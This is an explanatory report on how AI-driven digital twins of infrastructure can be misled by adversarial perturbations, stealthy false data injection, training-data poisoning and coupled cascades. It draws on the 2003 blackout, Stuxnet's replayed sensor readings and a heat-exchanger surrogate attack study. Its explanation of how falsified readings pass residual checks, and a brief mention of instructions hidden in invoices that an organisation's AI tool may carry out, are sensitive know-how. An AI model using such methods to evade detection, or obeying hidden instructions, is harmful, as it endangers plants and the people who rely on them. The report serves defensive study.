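# Robustness of AI-driven digital twins of infrastructure and factories to adversarial data and cascading failure

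## What a digital twin is and how a false reading can spread through it

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a pumping station, a power grid or a production line. It receives live data from the system and keeps adjusting to match it. Operators use the twin to estimate conditions that no sensor measures directly and to forecast what the system will do next. The twin's output may go to a person as advice, or straight to the machinery as a command. Many twins now contain machine-learning models, partly because a trained network can produce results at once in cases where a full engineering simulation would be too slow to help run a plant.

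This arrangement makes the physical system depend on the model's data. A falsified sensor reading may only put a wrong number on a screen, which an experienced operator ignores. But the number can also enter a forecast, then a schedule, then the setting of a valve or circuit breaker, and the disturbance can spread to a neighbouring system that has its own twin. In a cascading failure, the loss or error of one part causes others to fail in turn.

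The idea of a digital twin is older than the term. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) traces the term to technology planning at NASA around 2010 and points to earlier related methods. Weather forecasters have long corrected their simulations with fresh observations. Model predictive control, an established engineering method, uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again from new measurements.

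### Models, shadows and twins

People use "digital twin" loosely, sometimes for any detailed 3D model. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorted published work by how closely the digital and physical sides connect. A digital model has no live link, so people enter data by hand, and a change on one side does not automatically change the other. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends nothing back. Only a digital twin in the strict sense exchanges data automatically in both directions. The review found few full twins and many more models and shadows. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) still uses the same categories.

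The National Academies' definition is looser about the return path. It requires live updating, an ability to predict, and an influence on decisions, but a human may make those decisions. A control-room display that an engineer reads before adjusting a pump is therefore a shadow under the strict scheme and a twin under the Academies' definition. The wider definition is more useful for tracing errors, because an operator who follows the advice closes the loop just as an automatic connection does, though more slowly and with some chance of noticing that something looks odd.

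*Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) compares a twin in "replication mode", which stays synchronised with the plant and may update it automatically, with one in "simulation mode", which runs in isolation. An attacker inside the simulation cannot trigger an automatic attack on the plant, because no feedback loop connects the two. The attacker can still cause damage more slowly and less directly, by re-running the simulation to learn how the plant behaves or by tampering with a security test so that engineers trust an unsafe design.

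### One reading, from sensor to pump

A reading passes through five steps: sensor, synchronisation, prediction, decision and physical action. Shih (2026), in *Infrastructure Interdependencies*, summarises a review of twin security in which Emma Junior Emmanuel shortens the chain to data, model and actuation, and warns that corruption at any stage can lead to a wrong physical operation.

For example, a water tank holds 5 metres of water, as the operator wants, but somebody has altered the transmitted reading so that it is always 2 metres too high. The sensor step therefore delivers a reading of 7 metres. In the synchronisation step, the twin estimates the most likely current condition of the system from this reading, its earlier estimate and any other measurements, a calculation called state estimation. Nothing contradicts the false reading, so the estimate moves to 7 metres. The prediction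 step runs the model forward and predicts that the tank will overflow by the afternoon. The decision step cuts the pumping schedule, and in the physical step the pump slows and the real level starts to fall.

The sensor then measures the lower level, and the falsification adds 2 metres again. Pumping stays low until the reading falls to 5 metres, when the tank holds only 3. Feedback would have corrected for a leak or a surge in demand, but it cannot correct a steady error in its own measurement, so the real level ends up off target by exactly the amount of the falsification.

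The result would differ for other tanks, because each step can shrink or enlarge the error it receives. An estimator that gives the bad sensor half the weight would pass on an error of 1 metre instead of 2. A level reading that was accurate when taken can also be wrong if it arrives an hour late, because the level may have changed. *Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) lists communication delays and partial data loss among the causes of a twin's state diverging from the real process.

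Machine learning is now used in all three middle steps. At synchronisation, neural networks reproduce the sensors' normal pattern so that software can flag departures from it; *BALLAST* (2026), a defence design for industrial control systems, uses such a network. At prediction, surrogate models replace slow physical simulations. At the decision step, engineers can compute a controller from recorded data without first modelling the plant. Lam and colleagues note that such models are hard to verify because they are opaque, especially where a model keeps learning in service and its behaviour may change unnoticed.

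### Random faults and chosen errors

Sensors can give false readings without an attack, and controllers often still work well. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days, with a controller that boosted ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. It compared this controller with an ideal one that used the true concentration. Their decisions differed in 2.59 percent of cases under ordinary random drift and in 7 percent under eight times that drift. Air quality barely changed, and even at the strongest drift the share of time above the threshold differed by about 0.2 percentage points.

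This is largely because needless and missed boosts roughly balanced in the simulation, and carbon dioxide builds up slowly enough that a single wrong decision has little effect. Smoothing the sensor signal with a median over three readings made things worse. It delayed the response, which raised disagreement under ordinary drift from 2.59 to 6.31 percent. The simulated drift averaged zero, however. An attacker would have good reason to introduce a steady bias instead, which Saad Saoud warns could do more damage to a threshold controller. The experiment left that case for future work.

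Let x be the true inputs to a model f, and y the correct output. In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker adds a change d to the inputs, chosen to make the error ‖f(x + d) − y‖ as large as possible within a set limit. The limit may keep the change to each input small or allow only a few inputs to change.

Errors chosen by an attacker can shift a model's output much more than random errors of the same size. Suppose a model adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and each input may be wrong by 1 unit in either direction. If the directions are random, most of the errors cancel and the output is typically off by about 1. If an attacker makes all the errors point the same way, the output is off by 10, though the individual readings look no worse. The total error grows in proportion to the number of inputs when an attacker chooses the directions, but only with the square root of that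 number when they are random, so with 1,000 inputs the attacker's error would be about 32 times the typical random one.

Real surrogates are nonlinear and can be far more sensitive to some inputs than to others. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies learned models of heat and flow in nuclear equipment. Changing 3 of 102 inputs produced a 34.2 percent error in the predicted fields.

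NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attackers with full knowledge of a model from those who can only send it inputs and see the outputs. Recent query-only attacks on image classifiers and similar systems often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone attacking a plant faces a further obstacle, because a set of false readings has to look like something the plant could do. NIST reports a similar problem in network security, where methods borrowed from image recognition tend to produce inputs that could not occur in practice.

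Attackers may also not use optimisation. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made by simple methods such as cropping and blurring. An adversarial test measures how bad an error within the limit can get, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to find or use that error.

False data injection and data poisoning differ in where the false data enters. False data injection replaces or alters readings before they reach a running model or controller, as in the tank example. The alteration may be an optimised perturbation or simply a constant value. Data poisoning falsifies the data used to train or retrain the model, so the damage is in place before the first live reading arrives.

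*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how falsified records can lead an engineer to choose a controller that makes a plant unstable. The engineer records how the plant responds to test inputs and computes the controller from those records. The controlled plant is stable if deviations from the target shrink at each step. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the deviation by a fixed number, which must be between −1 and 1 for the plant to be stable. The falsified records make this multiplier appear higher or lower than it is by a fixed amount. If it appears 2 higher and the engineer achieves an apparent multiplier of 0.5, the plant looks stable, but the true multiplier is −1.5, so every deviation changes sign and grows by half at each step.

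Digge and colleagues prove that, for any shift of 2 or more, no controller that stabilises the plant described by the records can stabilise the real one. The attacker needs neither a model of the plant nor knowledge of the engineer's method. The proof covers linear systems in which sensors measure every state variable, and the supporting experiments are numerical simulations, so neither shows how well the attack would work on a nonlinear plant with few sensors.

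Injection and poisoning are hard to separate in a twin that keeps retraining on its own live data, because a false reading that misleads the current estimate also becomes part of a later training set.

### Why false readings can pass a consistency check

The usual safeguard checks the residual, which is the difference between a measured value and the value the twin predicts. Small residuals are normal because no sensor is perfect, but a large one raises an alarm. The check works well against broken sensors, whose readings disagree with those of their neighbours. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes false data that the check misses.

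In their setting a control centre has m meter readings, z, and wants to know n state variables, x. In the linear approximation that grid engineers often use, z = Hx plus measurement noise, where the matrix H encodes the layout and electrical properties of the grid. The software computes a best estimate x̂ and checks whether the length of the residual z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold. Now suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any c. That is precisely the change the meters would show if the true state had moved by c, so the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

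z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. An attack that keeps the residuals, or whatever else a detector examines, within their normal range is a stealthy attack.

Suppose two level meters on one tank both read 5 metres, and a digital twin estimates the level by averaging them. If an attacker raises one reading by 2 metres, the estimate becomes 6 metres and each meter differs from it by 1 metre, which can raise an alarm. If the attacker raises both readings by 2 metres, the estimate becomes 7 metres and both meters match it, so there is no disagreement to trigger the alarm.

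The attack is difficult because the attacker has to know the grid's current configuration and alter the right meters. The configuration changes with maintenance and outages, and normally only the control centre has it. Many of the meters are behind substation fences. Liu and colleagues prove that, on a grid with m meters and n state variables, controlling any set of more than m − n meters is always enough. For the tank, which has two meters and one state variable, that means controlling both meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to alter can need far fewer, because each meter on a grid depends on only a few nearby state variables. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test network with 1,122 meters, falsifying one chosen state variable by a chosen amount required altering 10 meters in most cases.

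They also note that the result is limited because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate on large grids and experienced staff may spot an anomaly that the software misses. However, an attacker who doesn't quite meet the exact condition can still avoid detection if the remaining discrepancy stays below the alarm threshold, which has to allow for ordinary measurement error.

The same reasoning applies to twins without a fixed matrix H, since a detector that looks only for contradictions will miss false readings that together describe a possible state of the plant. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulates a deliberately imperfect attack of this kind. Even when a residual is large, the cause may be a worn sensor or a storm rather than an attack.

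A learned twin's predictions can follow falsified readings, so that the twin and the sensors agree on the wrong answer. *BALLAST* adds an independent check of the mass balance, the rule that inflow minus outflow must equal the change in stored water. If the twin and sensors agree but the balance fails, the readings are suspect; if they disagree while the balance holds, the fault lies in the twin. In tests with 10 percent of the data poisoned, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 78.5 percent to 12.1 percent. The check makes a stealthy attack harder because the attacker must falsify more data consistently. An attacker who falsifies both the levels and the command logs so that the mass balance still holds can defeat it. *BALLAST* sets that case aside on the ground that it requires deep access to both the plant's data archive and its control logic.

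### When two twins feed each other

An error can also spread between two twins that exchange data, because each can take in the other's error and send it back. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real utility.

Twin A forecasts electricity demand for a district. Twin B schedules the pumps of a large water company and brings pumping forward when A forecasts a tight afternoon. A counts B's planned pumping as part of demand. A falsified reading puts an error d into A's forecast. Write a for A's total error and b for B's. If A takes up a fraction g₁ of B's error, and B responds to A's error with a factor g₂, then

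a = d + g₁b and b = g₂a.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = d / (1 − g₁g₂). The product g₁g₂ is the loop gain, the factor that multiplies an error on each trip around the loop.

With g₁ = 0.5 and g₂ = 1.5, the loop gain is 0.75. A false reading that initially shifts A's forecast by 10 megawatts causes an error of 17.5 megawatts after one round and about 23 after two, and the error eventually settles at 40. B's error settles at 60. In general, A's error settles at 4d and B's at 6d, even though nobody has tampered with B's sensors. Once the operator removes the false reading, the errors shrink by a quarter each round.

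If g₂ rises to 2.2, the loop gain becomes 1.1 and the errors never settle, so the formula's result, a = −10d, is meaningless. Even a false reading that lasts for a single round leaves an error that grows by 10 percent each round and more than doubles in eight rounds. If the false reading persists, the error grows faster. The growth stops when the pumps reach full capacity, another limit cuts in, or a person intervenes. Repairing the falsified sensor stops new error from entering the loop, but the existing error keeps growing. To stop it, someone has to break the loop or lower one of the gains.

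Coupling can also reduce an error. If B cut its pumping whenever A's forecast rose, g₂ would be negative, and with g₂ = −1.5 A's error would settle at about 0.57d, smaller than if the twins had never exchanged data. The effect of coupling depends on the sign and size of the gains, which in real systems vary with load, time of day and how near the equipment is to its limits. The National Academies warn that nonlinear coupling among the parts of a twin may produce new instabilities.

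### Three routes from one system to the next

Failures can spread between physically connected systems even if the systems exchange no data. If a falsified forecast leads a grid operator to switch off the wrong line, the water company's pumps lose power whether or not the company has a digital twin. Its sensors then report the outage accurately, so a search for false data in the company's systems would find nothing. Overloads also spread physically from one power line to another, as in the North American blackout of August 2003.

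Data passed between twins can spread an error before anything physical has gone wrong. The water company receives a false forecast and reschedules its pumps while the grid is still working normally. Checking incoming data can help here, for instance by comparing the forecast with the company's own measurements. The distinction between physical and informational links predates digital twins. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* describes infrastructures as depending on each other both physically and through information and communications technologies, and its examples include the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite.

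If two utilities run the same forecasting model, the same pattern of inputs can mislead both and bring both down, even if no pipe, wire or data link connects them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which separate systems fail at once because they depend on the same component, data or model. Unlike in a cascade, neither failure causes the other, but a common-mode failure can start cascades in several places at once. A backup twin is also a weaker check if it uses the same model as the main one, because it will tend to confirm the main one's mistakes, much as the second tank meter did.

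An attack may work on several models even if they are not identical. NIST describes attacks that researchers devised on one model and that then worked on another, as well as single perturbations that fool several neural network designs. The best-known demonstrations used image classifiers, which are quite different from models that make forecasts about pumps.

Researchers have tested these links very unevenly. Liu and colleagues traced the error as far as the state estimate, but not how operators would respond to it. The nuclear surrogate study measured the prediction. Digge and colleagues and Saad Saoud measured the physical behaviour of the plant or the air in the rooms, though in simulation and within a single system. Lam and colleagues warn of errors cascading through interconnected twins, but their paper is a review of other reviews and measures no cascade. A large error at one link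 can fade at the next, as it did in the simulated building, or grow, as it does in a loop with a gain of 1.1. Prediction error is therefore no substitute for a measurement of physical damage, and neither shows how a neighbouring system would be affected.

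## Real failures: the 2003 blackout, Stuxnet and attacks since

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and estimates of the US cost run from $4 billion to $10 billion. Investigators reconstructed, minute by minute, both the wrong information in the control rooms and the physical collapse of the grid. The blackout involved no attacker and no AI, but grid operators already relied on a live computer model of the network, and that model did not work for most of the afternoon.

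### The grid model that stopped solving

A grid's state estimator computes the voltage at each junction and the flow on each line, using measurements from part of the network and a list of which lines are in service. A second program, contingency analysis, uses that estimate to predict what would happen if a particular line or generator failed. Together the two programs come close to meeting the National Academies' definition of a digital twin, under which people can make the decisions.

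The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability for FirstEnergy and other utilities, normally ran its estimator every five minutes. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result that disagreed badly with the measurements. A line owned by another utility, Cinergy, had gone out of service, but MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically. An analyst corrected the status and had a good estimate by 13:00. He had switched off the five-minute timer while troubleshooting, and he went to lunch without switching it back on.

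Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and disconnected at 14:02, but MISO's model still listed it as in service. An engineer worked out which line was causing the failure. According to the task force's timeline of computer events, he got a valid result at 15:08 with the line removed from the model. MISO's operators then checked their outage schedule and told him, wrongly, that the line was working, so he put it back and the estimator failed again. At about 15:29 MISO phoned PJM, the neighbouring grid coordinator, which confirmed the outage. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

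In the equation z = Hx + noise, H includes the list of working lines. Liu and colleagues' attack falsifies the readings z so that they fit H. In 2003 the readings were right but H was wrong, which left a large residual. The consistency check therefore worked, and MISO's staff knew their estimate was bad. But without a good estimate, they could not run the contingency analysis that would have given early warning. A data error that is easy to detect can still be useful to an attacker if it takes a long time to correct.

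### Alarms that failed without an alarm

Separately, alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied the Cleveland and Akron area, stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event. When the main server failed at 14:41, the system automatically moved its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. Some chart recorders kept scrolling but drew a flat line at the last valid value, and the task force found no indication that any operator noticed.

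FirstEnergy's computers mostly kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and neighbouring utilities, but its operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had happened. AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. The company's IT staff knew that the servers had failed, and they restarted the main one at 15:08. The restart did not restore the alarms, but the IT staff didn't ask the control room whether they were working. At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers."

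By then FirstEnergy had lost three of its main lines. A 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie had shut down at 13:31, so the area was importing more power over long-distance lines.

| Time | 345-kilovolt line | Load at failure, % of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44 | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88 | Contact with a tree |
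| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93 | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | about 120 | Relay reacted to an overload as if to a short circuit |

The first three lines failed while operating within their limits, because trees had grown into the clearance beneath them. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Starting at 15:39, sixteen of the smaller 138-kilovolt lines also failed as they overheated and sagged onto whatever was below. One of them carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating until it disconnected at 16:05:55. The Sammis-Star line disconnected two seconds later.

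### How the blackout spread

A protective relay disconnects a line when it measures the low voltage and high current typical of a short circuit. A severe overload on a weakened grid produces similar measurements, so the relay on the Sammis-Star line disconnected it even though there was no short circuit. The relay's measurements were correct, but its built-in rule could not distinguish the overload from a short circuit. Many other relays then disconnected lines for the same reason, including some that engineers had set to react to faults far beyond the ends of their own lines.

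From 16:10:36, lines disconnected one after another across western Ohio and into Michigan. With those routes gone, power surged anticlockwise around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, towards eastern Michigan and northern Ohio, and relays responded by cutting more lines. Within seconds the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet its demand, and it broke into smaller islands. Some stabilised, including most of New England, but much of the rest lost power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The surges weakened with distance, and the denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them.

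The tree contacts, sagging lines and power surges were physical failures, while the missing line statuses, forgotten timer and stalled alarms were information failures that put no extra current on any line. The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line was both physical and informational. According to the investigators' simulations, it had no significant effect on power flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area, and it contributed to the blackout only by stopping MISO's estimator from solving.

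The informational failures used up the time people had to act. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have averted the blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load at the time, and 2.4 percent of the demand that eventually lost power. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for making such a cut, and its operators did not know that a cut was needed.

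Even the reference data differed between control rooms. FirstEnergy rated the Sammis-Star line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a unit of line capacity, for both normal and emergency use. MISO, PJM and AEP used 950 for normal operation and 1,076 for emergencies. A flow of 1,200 would have exceeded their emergency limit while staying within FirstEnergy's normal limit. At 15:56 PJM phoned FirstEnergy to warn that the line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

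A working state estimator at MISO might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had its own estimator and contingency analysis, both probably running, but nobody consulted the analysis that afternoon. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report by NERC, the North American grid's reliability council, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations responsible.

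The task force's security investigators found no evidence of sabotage or a computer attack, and no support for a claim of responsibility attributed to al-Qaeda. They relied on interviews, telephone transcripts and intelligence, and judged it unnecessary to examine firewall and intrusion-detection logs. Those sources alone would be weak evidence against subtle data manipulation. However, field teams found burnt and damaged trees, and a tree-trimming crew saw one of the contacts between a line and a tree, so tree contact can explain the line failures without an attack.

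### Stuxnet and the replayed readings

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, deliberately hid physical damage from operators. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fragile centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. Engineers call a connected group of centrifuges a cascade, a term unrelated to cascading failure. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two very different attacks.

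The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. The malware took over the controllers of the plant's protection system, each of which managed the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas could flow in but not out. The malware fed the recording to the control-room screens, the software alarms and the plant's legitimate control program, which kept running although its commands no longer had any effect. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an attack on six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, apparently active by late 2007.

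Operators, alarms and protection logic all depended on one controller for their data, so a single intrusion misled them all in a common-mode failure. As a further safeguard, each stage of a cascade had its own small pressure controller, which should have opened an exhaust valve. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the malware recalibrated the pressure sensors so that these pressure controllers treated any pressure as normal. They were separate hardware, but the main controller could rewrite their settings, so they gave no independent check.

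The attackers also had to falsify the pressure readings where gas entered and left each cascade, since a blocked flow would have produced abnormal pressures there and set off an alarm. This is close to the case *BALLAST* sets aside, in which an attacker has enough access to falsify everything a balance check uses. A digital twin fed by the same controllers would have received the same 21 seconds of data, but a program reading separately wired sensors could have caught the discrepancy. The exact repetition every 21 seconds was also a clue, because real sensor noise does not repeat that way.

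The later attack, introduced in 2009, changed the centrifuges' rotor speed. It ran them at 84,600 revolutions per minute instead of 63,000 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. During each run, the malware suspended the control program that normally updated the speeds stored in the controller's memory. Any screen that read from that memory would have kept showing the last normal values, much like FirstEnergy's flat charts. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen value looked right. Langner found that this attack did not replay recorded values, although many accounts say it did. If staff in the centrifuge hall had taken off their ear protection, they could have heard the machines slow down without relying on data from the controller.

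The physical damage from Stuxnet can only be estimated. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain, and judged that Stuxnet could have been the cause. By February 2011, the newspaper Dawn reported, they believed Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges deployed, though Iran continued to stockpile enriched uranium. Langner is more cautious, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the malware infected, and the centrifuges were so unreliable that the problems of 2009 could have had another cause. The evidence for how Stuxnet deceived the plant's operators is much stronger, because it comes from the code.

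### Attackers who use AI

In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers were searching for Siemens S7 industrial controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The main targets included factories and energy, water and chemical facilities. The S7 family includes both types of controller that Stuxnet attacked.

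The agencies call the threat active but assess the activity as probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks. Siemens told TechCentral.ie that it had found no new vulnerabilities and no increase in attacks. Both accounts can be true because the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and poor configuration, and a manufacturer may not learn of every probe against its customers' equipment. SecurityWeek reported attacks on industrial control and related systems in at least 12 US states, with no confirmed disruption of water supplies.

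The agencies expect AI to sharply reduce the expertise and time needed to write a working script for such an attack. But Stuxnet's developers also needed to know in detail how the valves, sensors and centrifuges at one plant worked together, and a script that can write to a controller does not provide that knowledge. An attacker may be able to learn some of it by reading a controller's data for long enough, and the agencies suspect that the attackers were doing this.

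On 5 December 2026, the FBI issued a broader warning. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes largely automated attacks since at least October on organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, attributes the wording to a Trump administration executive order. She adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. The technical signs that the FBI lists mostly concern login systems, web services and password guessing. An intruder could use such access to move towards a plant's control network, but the FBI describes data theft, not manipulation of a physical process.

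### No confirmed case of a deceived twin

In all of these 2026 attacks, the attackers used AI as a tool. The FBI only briefly discusses attacks that instead deceive an AI model the victim relies on. It warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer tickets, and that an organisation's own AI tool may then carry them out. It recommends requiring human approval before any such tool makes payments or changes records or settings. The FBI's warning concerns tools that read text, and the agency cites no particular incident. Neither the FBI nor the agencies behind the Siemens advisory report a confirmed case in which an adversarial perturbation deceived a deployed digital twin.

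Such an attack could easily go unrecognised. In 2007 someone submitted a sample of the earlier version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been discovered without the cruder version that followed. Frequent equipment failures also helped to hide it, because centrifuges at Natanz broke so often that the control-room display had a routine symbol for one that was out of service. A falsified input to a forecasting model would leave even less evidence. There might be no malware on the twin's computer, only a few readings within their normal range and a wrong forecast that could pass for ordinary error.

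To identify the attack afterwards, investigators would need the data the model received, an independent record of what the sensors measured, and the version of the model then running. A company may not have kept all three. In the Siemens advisory, the agencies ask companies to report the date and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected and the type of equipment, but not a model's inputs or predictions, so the instructions would not prompt a company to check these. A company that suspects manipulation may also prefer not to publicise it.

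It is also possible that nobody has yet carried out such an attack on a working plant. Fooling a twin takes knowledge of the model and of the process it represents. The attackers in the Siemens case were looking for internet-exposed controllers that still had default passwords, and anyone who can write to such a controller can change its settings directly.

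## A reactor heat exchanger: falsifying a few inputs to a learned model

The evidence that chosen false readings can mislead a twin's model comes from experiments, because no such attack on a working plant has been confirmed. In *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin*, Patterson, Parmar and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to mislead a learned model that flags abnormal sensor patterns in a vehicle. When they added noise to three of the model's 15 channels, it flagged a normal sequence as an anomaly. "White-box" means that the attacker knows the model's internals, but the noise was random and did not use that knowledge. The paper concludes that an attacker could make a real anomaly look normal, but its example is a false alarm.

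*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, from March 2026, is far more thorough. It attacks learned models of a heat exchanger similar to designs that engineers are studying for advanced reactors. All the data came from simulations.

### From boundary conditions to a flow field

Engineers usually calculate the flow through a heat exchanger with a physics solver, which divides the space into small cells and solves the equations of motion and heat. Here each run took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor. A neural operator is a surrogate model that learns from many such runs to predict the whole solution inside the exchanger directly from the conditions at the boundary. The trained models took about 2 milliseconds.

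A common design, DeepONet, has two networks. One reads the boundary conditions u and produces coefficients b₁(u), b₂(u) and so on. The other reads a location y and produces the values t₁(y), t₂(y) and so on of a set of learned spatial patterns. The prediction at that location is

b₁(u)t₁(y) + b₂(u)t₂(y) + … + a constant.

Each coefficient multiplies a pattern that covers the whole space, so a false input from one sensor can change the prediction far from that sensor.

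The heat exchanger models took 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points along the channel. They predicted pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 mesh points, or 15,908 numbers in all. The researchers trained four architectures on 1,236 simulations and tested them on another 310. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat values as a sequence. POD-DeepONet builds each field from 32 fixed patterns extracted from the training data. MIMONet and NOMAD process all 100 values at once and use no fixed patterns. On unaltered test data, all four had errors of 1.3 to 1.5 percent, so ordinary validation would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

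### Searching for the most damaging inputs

The simulated attacker could falsify up to one, three, five or ten inputs, and could run the model freely but not look inside it. The attacker searched for damaging falsifications using differential evolution, a method that starts with a varied group of candidates, runs each through the model, combines them into new candidates and keeps those that do more damage. One attack took about two minutes.

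If b stands for the true inputs, b′ for the falsified ones and f for the model, the study measured damage as

‖f(b′) − f(b)‖ / ‖f(b)‖,

the change in the model's prediction relative to the size of the original prediction. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the search pushed this figure above 30 percent.

| Model | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest error in any attack, % |
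|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 | 38 |
| NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 | 48 |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 37 |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 | 63 |

At a threshold of 10 percent, one false input made three of the models fail in every test case and NOMAD fail in 87 percent of cases. At 20 percent, one false input caused failure in 52 to 71 percent of cases. At 40 percent, one false input never caused failure, and only S-DeepONet failed often when the attacker could change more inputs.

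According to the paper's abstract, changing fewer than 1 percent of the inputs raises errors to between 37 and 63 percent. Those figures are the lowest and highest values in the last column, which shows the worst result for each model. The average error in successful attacks was 24 to 42 percent. With 102 inputs, fewer than 1 percent means a single input, but the 63 percent error required changing several.

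Random changes within the same limits passed the 30 percent threshold in at most 8.7 percent of cases, and usually in fewer than 2 percent. Even so, the average errors listed for them range from 5 to 23 percent, well above the normal 1.5 percent. The comparison also overstates the search's advantage when only one input changes. In three of the models, every successful single-input attack altered the inlet speed or temperature, and a random choice among 102 inputs picks one of those two only once in 51 tries on average. Always falsifying the inlet speed might have worked nearly as well as the search, but the study didn't test this.

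The success rates are also not an upper limit. In a separate comparison, an attack that used the model's internals succeeded on NOMAD in 82 percent of cases with ten inputs, compared with 66 percent for differential evolution. It did much worse on S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet.

### Why the most concentrated model was not the easiest to exploit

To explain the differences, the researchers measured how strongly the whole predicted field responds to a small change in each input. Call this sensitivity sᵢ for input i. The effective perturbation dimension is

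d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²).

If only one input has any effect, d is 1. If two inputs matter equally and the rest have no effect, d is 2, and if all 102 matter equally, d is 102. POD-DeepONet scored 1.02, S-DeepONet 4.35, NOMAD 31.3 and MIMONet 31.9.

A low score should help an attacker who can reach only a few sensors. This held for a single false input, where POD-DeepONet was the easiest of the four models to exploit at both the 20 and 30 percent thresholds. But its other inputs have almost no effect, so access to ten inputs raised the attack success rate only from 24.5 to 29.6 percent. An attacker who can change three of S-DeepONet's roughly four influential inputs can combine their effects, and the success rate against that model rose from 17.1 to 94.5 percent.

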